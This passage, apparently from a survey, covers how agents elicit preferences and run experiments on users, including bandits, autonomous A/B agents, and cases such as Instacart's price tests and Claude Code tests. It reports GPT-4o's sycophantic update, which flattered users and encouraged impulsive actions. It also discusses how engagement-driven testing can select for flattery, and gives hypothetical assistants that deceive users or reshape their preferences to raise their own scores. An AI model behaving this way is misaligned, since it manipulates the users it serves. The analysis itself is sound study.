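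### Informative questions that people can answer

Suppose a kitchen robot could reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second and wants to know which speed its owner prefers. The question that cuts the range in half is whether 4.9 is better than 5.1, and nobody can see the difference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example to show what is wrong with volume removal. The travel assistant has the same problem:

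| Flights offered | Speed-lover picks the first | Price-lover picks the first | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h for €600, or 8 h for €100 | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 3 h for €600, or 3 h 12 min for €580 | 53% | 47% | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Two identical flights | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

All three pairs remove the same volume. The assistant can't predict the answer to the first because it doesn't know what the user wants, and it can't predict the other two because the user would answer almost at random. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options always gets the highest possible score. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on a more useful question before it finds this one.

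Their alternative is information gain, which for a question can be written as

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the person's weights, so it measures how hard the person finds the choice. The difference is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.997 = 0.003 bits for the second. The formula favours easy questions without an extra term for ease.

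In simulations of four robot tasks, this change reduced the average number of wrong answers per user from 5.1–6.0 to 2.8–3.5. The test was favourable because the simulated users followed the same choice model that the robot used to pick its questions. The researchers also recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had everyone rank the features by importance before starting, so the study provides little evidence about people who haven't made up their minds.

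Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and prove that the robot should stop as soon as the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. The robot needs to look only one question ahead because, on average, earlier answers only reduce the information a later one can add.

### Questions that could change the choice

A robot following this rule may still ask about things that make no difference to what it does. Decision theorists start from the choice itself. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that an agent can usually make the best decision without knowing all of a person's preferences, since many of them concern outcomes that can't occur or barely affect the result. The standard measure is again the expected value of information, which Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based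 Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, write as

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) · EU*(after r) − EU*(now),

where r runs over the possible answers to question q and EU* is the expected utility of the best available choice.

In the example, booking either flight without asking has an expected score of −4.5. Booking according to the user's answer raises this to about −3.1, so the question is worth 1.4 points. If the airline cut the price of the direct flight to €100, both kinds of user would want it. Asking whether the user would pay €500 to save five hours would still yield 0.72 bits, but it would not improve this booking.

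Boutilier's questions often take the form of a gamble. The assistant might ask whether the user would rather have the flight with a stop for certain, or a ticket with a 70% chance of the best trip and a 30% chance of the worst. If the best trip has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, a preference for the certain flight means its utility is above 0.7. These questions measure how strongly a person prefers something, which a ranking doesn't, but they require people to reason about probabilities.

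*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) presents a method that always asks the question with the highest value and stops when the expected loss from acting on current information falls below a chosen threshold. Boutilier objects that judging questions one at a time can end the questioning too early when no single answer could change the choice but two together could, as in the tiger puzzle. His 2002 method therefore plans whole sequences of questions, treating the person's utilities as the hidden state of a POMDP.

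The calculation can also be too slow for a conversation. A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs, and the value of asking about each pair depends on which item the system would recommend after each answer. Vendrov and colleagues start with hypothetical items, adjust their features step by step to make the question more valuable, and then substitute the nearest real items. They also generate questions about partly described items, such as whether the user would rather have a direct flight or save €500. These questions are easier to answer than comparisons of two full itineraries, especially aloud.

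### Letting a language model ask

All these methods need a list of features in advance. If the assistant's list contains only time and price, it will never find out that the user is afraid of small planes. A language model can ask about anything. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works when the model has no explicit belief or formula for scoring questions. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for the person to judge.

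The study had 388 participants, each of whom spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from the transcript. Some participants wrote a description of their preferences instead of answering questions. Questioning gave better predictions than these descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral subject. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. These results are good evidence that a capable model can ask useful questions without any mathematics, but they don't show whether it chose the best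 ones or when it should have stopped. Open questions can also lead people to reveal more than the task requires, and some chatbots are designed to extract personal details in this way.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that helps an assistant adapt its answers to a new user's preferences, such as a liking for formal definitions or jokes. CAPE first learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to go together. For a new user, it keeps an explicit belief, in the form of a probability distribution over a hidden user type, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reply. It scores questions either by their information gain about the type or by how uncertain the answer is, whichever worked better on validation data. If a user rejects a conversational tone, CAPE raises the probability that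 they want formality and may ask about definitions next.

Simulated users answered five questions each, on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. On a scale where 0 is a response written with no knowledge of the user and 100 is one written with their full profile, CAPE averaged 80.8. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5. But a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 75.5, so the five questions added only about 5 points. Choosing the questions adaptively mattered even less, since five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones. Most of CAPE's advantage came from knowing what other people like. That may be enough for a typical user, but someone with unusual tastes would gain more from being asked.

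*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask about people's preferences, using profiles with missing facts. A language model first takes a description of someone's taste in films, writes a question for each fact, and orders the questions from general to specific. A program then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, and the questioning model learns to ask the question that would recover the fact just deleted. In use, the model keeps a list of the questions and answers so far, but doesn't use a numerical score to choose the next question. It has learned to ask about topics such as genre and decade first, and about special effects and humour later.

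The test used film profiles that a language model had written from people's rating histories, and a second model played the user. After up to ten questions, the researchers compared the recovered profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, two measures of overlapping wording that run from 0 to 1. Training clearly made the questioner better at recovering profiles, raising ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49. But both scores rise with any recovered fact, whether or not it would change which film the system recommends, so they have the weakness that Boutilier's approach was meant to avoid.

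Both of these experiments used simulated users. Li and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for their participants, and found that the models were good substitutes for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgments. Simulated users also answer from a fixed profile, which real people may not have.

### Preferences that are planted, unsettled or contradictory

Boutilier's model assumes that asking a question does not change the person's utilities. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you pay €40 more to avoid changing planes in Frankfurt?" Perhaps 10% of travellers already wanted to avoid Frankfurt and say yes. The other 90% had never thought about it, but 30% of them also say yes because the question makes Frankfurt sound like a problem. So 37% say yes, and only about a quarter of those had the preference beforehand. The question is still a probe, because the assistant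 chose it to learn from the reaction, but it created some of the preferences it was supposed to measure.

That isn't always bad. If Frankfurt really does have long queues, the user has learned something relevant from the question, and Li and colleagues' participants reported that the model's questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. One check is to reword the question and see whether the answer stays the same. A user who would also decline to save €40 by changing in Frankfurt probably means it. Li and colleagues looked for changed preferences by comparing people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written a description. The two groups gave similar judgments on the test cases. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but individual changes could have cancelled out, and writing a description may itself have changed what people thought.

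A person with no settled preference causes a different error. Suppose the user minds an extra hour as much as an extra hundred euros, so our two flights both score −4.5 and the user picks one at random. If the assistant's user model includes only speed-lovers and price-lovers, it becomes 95% sure that the user is whichever type the choice suggests. If it asks a similar question, the second answer has a 50% chance of matching the first, which would make the assistant 99.8% sure of a preference that doesn't exist. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "About Equal". With the setting from their simulations, this user would choose that option 46% of the time, compared with 10% for a speed-lover or price-lover. The assistant can learn from this only if its user model includes people who weigh time and money equally.

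The assistant can book either flight for someone who is indifferent, but someone who hasn't worked out what they want needs help doing so. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, argue that people may discover what they mean by a word such as "originality" only when they see it applied. Their system turns the user's description into a computable measure, shows the results and lets the user revise it. A travel assistant could do the same for a "comfortable" flight by showing which flights its interpretation ranks highest. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer people towards the system's own categories. We may not be able to say exactly when help becomes steering if the person's preference is still forming.

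A user may say that price matters most but keep buying expensive direct flights. With the figures used earlier, an answer that is right 95% of the time favours "price" by 19 to 1, while each direct booking favours "speed" by 4.5 to 1, so two bookings almost exactly cancel out the answer. This assumes the bookings are independent. If an employer paid for both, they may be no evidence of the user's preference.

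The answer and the bookings may also reflect different things. Sadigh notes that the preferences people express in comparisons can differ from the reward they would pursue in practice. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that email addresses should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This person had probably just forgotten a case, so the later judgment is the better guide. A traveller who has resolved to spend less and keeps giving in is harder to help, because following past behaviour would mean helping them break their resolution. More data won't settle whether the assistant should follow the resolution or the past behaviour. It could mention the conflict and ask which should count for this trip, since the answer decides the booking.

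### When to ask and when to act

Questions are most useful when trying something out would be expensive or hard to undo. An assistant can ask about a non-refundable ticket without buying one, or about a trip nobody has planned yet. A person can also give a reason, such as a fear of small planes, that the agent's user model doesn't contain. Someone asked directly usually knows that the agent wants to learn something, and can refuse to answer or correct a misunderstanding.

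Actions are better than questions when people can't predict their own reactions. *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (2012) describes "conceptual" queries, in which people imagine completing a task with two versions of software that suggests shortcuts in a toolbar. Someone may be unable to imagine how annoying a longer toolbar would be but could find out by using one for a few minutes, so a short trial would be better than a question, provided the person can easily switch back.

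Asking also fails when there is no time for an answer, or when the question changes the hidden state. A car can't hold a conversation with the driver in the next lane, and a message asking whether the driver is paying attention would itself be a distraction. People may also have a reason to conceal the truth. The hider in the robot's game of hide-and-seek wouldn't say where it was going, and a traveller who suspects that the assistant will raise the fare won't reveal the most they would pay. Even a well-chosen question interrupts the traveller, and a small improvement in the booking may not be worth the interruption.

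The assistant can sometimes combine acting with asking. If the airline holds seats for free for a day, the assistant can reserve the direct flight and ask whether to keep it. The user then judges a real flight at a real price, and a mistake is easy to undo. But some people will keep the reservation only because it is already there, so the assistant should treat a yes as weaker evidence of what the user wants than a request to switch.

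## Experiments run on users

A company whose travel assistant serves thousands of people can show the fast flight first to some of them and the cheap flight first to others, then see which group books more often. User experiments like this one give different users different versions of something, usually at random, to compare their reactions. The most common kind is the A/B test, which *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) describes as the way technology services learn what works for their customers.

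### Comparing two versions

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns each user to version A or version B and compares the two groups on a chosen outcome, such as the share of users who book. If the company instead showed the fast flight first on weekdays and the cheap one first at weekends, business travellers could make the fast flight look popular. Random assignment spreads business travellers roughly evenly across both groups, and does the same for traits that nobody thought to record.

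Chance can still produce a difference between groups. Suppose 31 of 50 users book when they see the fast flight first, and 24 of another 50 book when they see the cheap one first. If the order made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about one time in six. With 1,000 users in each group and the same shares booking (620 and 480), a gap that large would almost never happen by chance.

Companies often add guardrail metrics, which must not get much worse while the main metric improves. Here a guardrail might be the share of users who cancel within a day, though the test would still not reveal any harm that no one had decided to measure.

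Simulated users could replace real ones in some of these experiments. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* proposes having AI agents act as the users in both groups, and checks the predictions against experiments that companies have already run. But such simulations may be misleading. The survey *AI4Research* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, simulated the participants in 154 classic psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, but also produced many unexpected significant results.

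### Shifting users while the test runs

An A/B test keeps sending half its users to the worse version until it ends. If the true booking rates are 62% and 48%, a test with 1,000 users in each group loses about 140 bookings. A bandit algorithm reduces this loss by shifting users during the test towards whichever version is performing better so far. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines, or one-armed bandits. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021), the original motivation for bandit algorithms was the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

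A bandit algorithm can't simply pick whatever looks best. If the first few users happen to like the fast flight, it might never try the other order again, even if that order is better. It needs some exploration, which means choosing an option for what it teaches, although another option looks better now. The usual measure of how well an algorithm manages this is its regret:

R(T) = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[total reward].

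Here T is the number of users, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two true success rates. Regret is the average number of successes lost by not knowing the better option from the start. Slivkins shows that if an algorithm fixes its amount of exploration in advance, its worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). If it adapts to the results so far, its worst-case regret grows only about as fast as √T. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first algorithm loses 10,000 successes and the second loses 1,000.

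Thompson sampling, an adaptive method, uses a beta distribution to represent uncertainty about each option's success rate. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), both options start at Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter of the distribution for the option shown, and each failure adds 1 to the second. For each new user, the algorithm draws one rate at random from each distribution and shows the option with the higher draw.

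Here are the first rounds for the travel assistant, with invented draws and reactions:

| User | Belief: fast first | Belief: cheap first | Chance of showing cheap first | Draws (fast, cheap) | Shown first | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,1) | 50% | 0.62, 0.35 | Fast | Books |
| 2 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,1) | 33% | 0.48, 0.71 | Cheap | Leaves |
| 3 | Beta(2,1) | Beta(1,2) | 17% | 0.77, 0.22 | Fast | Leaves |
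| 4 | Beta(2,2) | Beta(1,2) | 30% | 0.55, 0.41 | Fast | Books |
| 5 | Beta(3,2) | Beta(1,2) | 20% | | | |

The second user sees the cheap flight first, which is exploration because the fast one looks better at that point, with an average estimated rate of 67% against 50%. Suppose that after 80 users, 40 of the 60 who saw the fast flight first have booked, as have 8 of the 20 who saw the cheap one first. The next user then has about a 2% chance of seeing the cheap flight first.

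Thompson sampling avoids giving users options that have almost no chance of being the best. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it would choose among three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Some users still get the third option because it might turn out to be the best, while trying the second again wouldn't help.

Thompson sampling never calculates information gain, but its choices still count as probes under the behavioural version of Ward and colleagues' test, which checks whether an agent's behaviour depends on there being something left to learn. If someone gave the algorithm the true booking rates, it would immediately stop showing the worse option.

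However, only 20 users saw the cheap flight first, so the estimate for that order remains rough. The comparison can also mislead if the mix of users changes during the test. Suppose the holiday season starts after the algorithm has begun to favour the fast flight. Most of the holidaymakers will then see the fast flight first, and if they book less often than business travellers whatever the order, they will lower that flight's average. An A/B test with a fixed 50/50 split avoids this problem.

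### Learning about everyone and learning about one person

The booking rates of 62% and 48% could come from two kinds of traveller. Suppose 60% of users prefer speed and 40% prefer a low price, and each kind books with a probability of 0.9 if the flight they prefer comes first and 0.2 if it doesn't. Showing the fast flight first gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, and showing the cheap one first gives 48%. The A/B test correctly shows that the fast flight should come first if everyone must see the same list, but 40% of users would be more likely to book if the cheap one came first.

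The hidden state in such a test is a property of the population. The company needs each traveller's reaction only as one count among a thousand, and it could delete the names without affecting the result.

A personalising agent uses each reaction to update its estimates for both that user and the whole population. It starts with a 60% probability that a new traveller prefers speed, because that is the share among earlier users. If the traveller turns down the fast flight, Bayes' rule lowers this probability to 16%, and the agent shows them the cheap flight first next time. The refusal also slightly lowers the agent's starting probability for the next new traveller. If the agent could always tell which travellers prefer speed and which prefer a low price, 90% of users would book.

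Who benefits depends on the kind of learning. A traveller who keeps using the assistant may see one poor offer and get better ones as a result. When a test is run on people who book once and never return, those who saw the worse list gain nothing, and later users benefit. Slivkins starts from the resulting problem that self-interested people would rather leave the exploring to others.

His solution relies on the platform having more information than its users. Suppose the assistant recommends one of two hotels in Lisbon. The first is equally likely to be worth 7 or 3 points to a guest, so guests expect 5. The second is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, so they expect 4. The first guest tries the first hotel and tells only the assistant how it was. If it was worth 3, the second hotel is the better choice, and the assistant can honestly recommend it to the next guest. If it was worth 7, later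 guests could still benefit if somebody tried the second hotel, which might be worth 8, but a guest who knew about the 7 would refuse.

Suppose the assistant recommends the second hotel anyway in just under a third of those cases. A guest who gets this recommendation can't tell whether the first hotel was poor. Following the recommendation gains 1 point in the half of all cases where the first hotel was poor and loses 3 points in just under a sixth of all cases, so on average it is slightly better than ignoring it. The method works only if the assistant withholds some of its information. In Slivkins's model, however, users know the policy, so they know that some recommendations are experiments, even if they can't tell which.

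### Systems that choose their own experiments

In an ordinary A/B test, a person decides what to compare, on whom and for how long. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) asked what changes when a system makes these decisions itself. They acknowledged that experiments on users were nothing new in computing, but argued that autonomous experimentation carries its own risks and raises open questions about how such systems are designed, how they affect users, and why some of the usual safeguards don't work well on them. They considered these questions urgent because they concern services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care, and because companies were already trying out the techniques on a massive scale. In their talk, they set out three principles from research ethics: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them, and distributing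 that risk fairly.

A committee could approve a test of two lists of flights before it starts, but it can't approve each of the travel bandit's choices in advance, because each choice depends on how earlier users reacted. There may also be no planned end at which to review the results.

Thompson sampling still chooses among options that people have written. Agents based on language models can write the options too, and since 2025 several research groups have let them design experiments on people. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) gave a team of agents a set of approved tests of memory and mental imagery. The agents proposed a hypothesis, calculated how many participants they needed, wrote the code to recruit them through Prolific (a website where people take part in studies for pay), analysed the results and drafted a paper. The study recruited 288 people.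 The software could have launched it without help, but the researchers checked the settings and launched it themselves, and two of them monitored messages from participants. Running the agents cost about $114 per project, while paying participants cost about $4,500. The agents wrote two further papers from the same data, although they had calculated that one of these papers needed 566 participants.

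Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, went further by letting each result shape the next experiment. Their system, AutoCog, starts with two theories of how people choose between products rated by experts of varying reliability. It looks for pairs of products on which the theories predict different choices, much as the cooking robot looked for moments when different recipes call for different actions. It then recruits people, compares their choices with the predictions, revises the weaker theory and starts again. In one run of ten studies with 250 people, the prediction error of its best theory fell from 0.093 to 0.0097.

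*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, Auto-Psych, which chooses its questions by information gain. The principle is the same as the robot car's, but the uncertainty is about which theory describes people in general. In one set of nine experiments, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. The best model the agents found had 17 parameters for the whole group and 6 for each participant, so it described individuals as well as the population.

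These systems were tightly restricted. Prystawski and colleagues gave their agents strict templates, added a consent form automatically and had ethics approval. Even so, because of an error in one template, people saw the pairs in order of information gain instead of random order. The error probably didn't harm the participants, but an automated system can repeat a mistake in every experiment it launches until somebody notices.

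Agents also run experiments on people who came to do something else. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes two agents that improve the recommendations on YouTube. The first runs every five minutes, proposing changes to the recommendation model and testing them on recorded data. The second runs once a day, ranks the candidates, and decides which to try on live users and when to end weak experiments. YouTube has adopted several of the resulting changes. The goal is to increase users' long-term satisfaction, which can't be observed directly, so the agents rely on measures that take days or weeks to collect. Their instructions also include guardrails, such as a limit on how far a certain measure may rise.

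At the short-video company Kuaishou, an agent runs successive tests on live users, reads the results and sets up the next round. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, give the formula that it uses to score each version:

U = Σ wⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δₖ).

The first sum adds up the changes in the main measures, such as sales. The second adds up the losses on guardrail metrics, and λ sets how heavily they count. Suppose all the weights w are 1 and λ is 2. A version that raises sales by 5% and lowers a guardrail by 1% scores 3, while a version that raises sales by 2% and harms nothing scores 2. As with the robot car, a large enough gain in one thing can outweigh harm to another. The agent also has rules for rejecting strategies that break critical constraints and for switching to a different approach when a guardrail is violated, so how much harm it accepts depends heavily on where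 those limits are set. Jiang and colleagues report that in one deployment the value of sales rose by 4.8% and every guardrail metric improved.

Other companies limit what their agents do alone. The agents in *AutoLR* (2026) work alone only until they have tested a candidate on recorded data and packaged it. In *MLE Agents* (2026), people control the live experiment and review the final model. The agent in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) helps to analyse experiments by choosing which procedures to run, but fixed code does all the calculations. By contrast, the agent in *CORAL* (2026) keeps intervening in a live recommender and adapts to the effects. The agents in *AgentX* (2026) also generate, build and evaluate recommendation experiments on their own.

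### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025, volunteers added the same groceries to their baskets on Instacart, an American delivery platform, at the same time and for the same store. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, ran five such tests with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union at three Safeway and two Target stores, and reported the results in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Because everyone shopped at once, ordinary price changes over the day couldn't explain the differences between the volunteers' prices.

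Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one store in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The total price of the same basket varied by about 7% on average.

The tests involved 437 people, but many sent in incomplete or incorrect screenshots, so the analysis rests on 193. Even two reliable screenshots would be enough to prove that different people saw different prices. The results are weaker evidence of how common the practice was, because the researchers chose the stores and the items, of which there were fewer than 100. The estimate that the differences could cost a family $1,200 a year applies the 7% to a year's groceries for four people, so it is roughly the gap between always being in the most expensive group and always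 being in the cheapest. A household that moved between groups would lose less, and might sometimes save money.

The researchers found no link between the prices people saw and their age, income, gender, race or previous use of Instacart. This fits the company's explanation that it assigned customers at random. The tests therefore measured how shoppers as a group responded to prices, such as how many still bought eggs at $4.79. Instacart had bought the pricing software, Eversight, in 2022, and advertised that the software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%. The company said on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment," and called the effect on any one shopper negligible.

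Instacart defended the tests as limited, short-term and randomised. It said that only ten retail partners used them and that shops have long tried different prices in different branches. Most customers saw the standard price. Instacart told CBS (2025) that prices "never change in real time". Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company said the tests didn't use shoppers' income, shopping history or other personal information.

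In Seattle, 62% of the volunteers saw a box of crackers at $4.89 and 8% saw it at $3.99. If the standard price was $4.89, most people saw it and a few got a discount, but shoppers had no way to know that. The claim that retailers set their own prices doesn't hold for Target, which told Groundwork Collaborative that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be. The comparison with shops is also weak, because people in a shop can see that everyone else faces the same price tag.

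On 22 December, about two weeks after the study came out, Instacart ended all tests of item prices. By then, the Federal Trade Commission had questioned the company about Eversight, as Godoy reported for Reuters. Instacart said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers", according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Shops and food brands can still test discounts and promotions on the platform. The volunteers had already seen something similar at one store, where everyone could buy ketchup for $4.99 but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

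### Two disputes over Claude Code

Claude Code is a software-writing agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In March 2026, a paying user objected to an unannounced test of its planning feature, which lays out the steps before the agent changes any code. People who rely on a tool for work have a practical reason to object to such tests, because if the plans suddenly get worse, they can't tell whether the cause is their own instructions, a fault in the product or an experiment.

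Many users complained about Claude Code's quality that spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. The update doesn't mention the test of the planning feature, so it leaves open whether the test made anyone's results worse.

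This case illustrates how little users can infer from their own experience. The three changes affected different groups at different times, and together they looked like one general decline. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden it. A user who has had a few bad sessions and cannot see the code has much less information.

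The second dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic changed its public pricing page to show that Claude Code was no longer part of the $20 monthly plan and required one costing at least $100. *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (Willison, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, said the company was running a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers weren't affected. Anthropic restored the page within hours. Avasare later said that updating the public page and the documentation for this test had been a mistake.

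Those statements are all that Anthropic confirmed. Willison at first doubted the 2% figure, because everyone he had talked to could see the new prices. Avasare's second statement explains how both could be true, since far more people can view a page than are in the test. Willison also guessed that the company wanted more revenue and had a culture of testing even bad ideas. After the page changed back, he guessed that the test was still running out of sight. These guesses are plausible but unconfirmed.

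The mistake also damaged the experiment. An A/B test is reliable only if what one group sees doesn't affect the other. People meant to see the old offer could read about the new one, and some might have signed up quickly before the price rose, or gone to a competitor. A count of sign-ups also leaves out people who aren't signing up. Willison, for example, already paid $200 a month, and because of the episode he lost an hour of work, some of his trust in the company, and his confidence that he should keep teaching people to use the product.

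### The flattering model that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had first run an A/B test with a small number of users, which recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results of the test and most other evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results.

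The test measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. A larger test would have had the same problem. Someone who tells the model about a reckless plan and gets praise for it may well press thumbs-up, so a harmful answer is counted as a success. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Short-term feedback can miss harm from praise that is pleasant on the first day, because the damage may take several weeks to develop.

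The A/B test was also weak because it judged the model partly by the same kind of rating used to train it. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such ratings even if it has other faults.

Averages can also hide rare harm. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, that would be 50,000 people, but a test on 10,000 users would include only about one.

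Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising New York Times reporting, says the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. By that account, the version won the A/B test because users came back more often, and managers approved it because they put engagement first.

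*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this could happen gradually, without anyone intending it. If a company keeps only the updates after which users return more often, it selects for whatever brings them back. That might include better answers, but also flattery, needless follow-up questions or a reluctance to recommend a competitor. According to the essay, this selection pressure has probably been weak so far, because each test supplies only one bit of information, whether to keep or discard the update. Agents that invent and test changes every day would supply many more bits.

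OpenAI responded by promising to check for sycophancy before each release, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned, in some cases, an early testing phase for users who opted in.

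## When a probe changes or deceives the person

An agent that asks a question or runs an experiment can change the person it is studying. Suppose the travel assistant measures the user's taste by offering the direct flight first and seeing whether the user takes it. If it truthfully adds that the cheaper route means a night on an airport bench, it is also influencing the user, because that fact may change which flight the user wants. If it claims that one seat is left when there are twenty, it is manipulating the user.

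*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from other influence by how it works. Persuasion covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does. It becomes manipulation when it deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion works by removing options, and nudging by rearranging them.

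One action can probe, influence and deceive a person at once. For example, an assistant might falsely say that only one seat is left on a flight to find out how badly the user wants it. An agent can also influence people unintentionally, even by asking a sincere question.

### Probes that change what they measure

Reactivity is a change in a person caused by the probe itself. Most of the planners described so far do not model it, because they treat the hidden state as fixed while the agent investigates it.

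A calm driver may become angry when a probing car cuts in. *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* lists sudden cut-offs among the causes of drivers' anger and notes that angrier drivers tend to drive more aggressively. If the driver speeds up to close the gap, a car that assumes a fixed hidden state will classify the driver as having been aggressive all along. This may predict the next few seconds well, but it is wrong about the cause, which was the probe. The correlation between anger and aggressive driving doesn't show how often a single nudge would provoke this reaction, and a gentle nudge is milder than a cut-off.

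The travel assistant can make the same mistake more slowly. Suppose half of all users start as speed-lovers and half as price-lovers, who accept the fast flight with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, as before. Each offer of the fast flight also has a 30% chance of turning a price-lover into a speed-lover before they reply, perhaps because a high fare at the top of the list starts to look normal. One user starts as a price-lover, refuses the first offer, then changes and accepts the next four. An assistant that assumes fixed tastes attributes the refusal to chance and becomes 98% sure that this user preferred speed from the start.

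After five offers, 92% of all users prefer speed, up from 50%. The assistant's predictions come true more and more often, so comparing them with later bookings wouldn't expose the error. To expose it, the company would have to withhold the offers from a random group of users and see that only half of them prefer speed.

A designer can include reactivity in a POMDP, which describes how each action may change the state. But a planner whose model includes its effects on people may change them to improve its own score. In this example, an assistant could make five offers and ignore every reply, and its uncertainty would still fall from 1 bit to 0.42 because its model predicts that nearly everyone prefers speed after the offers. Rewarding good bookings instead of information doesn't remove the problem. If a right booking is worth 10, booking the fast flight for everyone is worth 5 on average before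 the offers and 9.2 after them. The designer has to decide whether to judge bookings by the user's preference before the offers or after them. Neither is always better, since some users may have discovered that they like arriving rested.

### How much a question changes people

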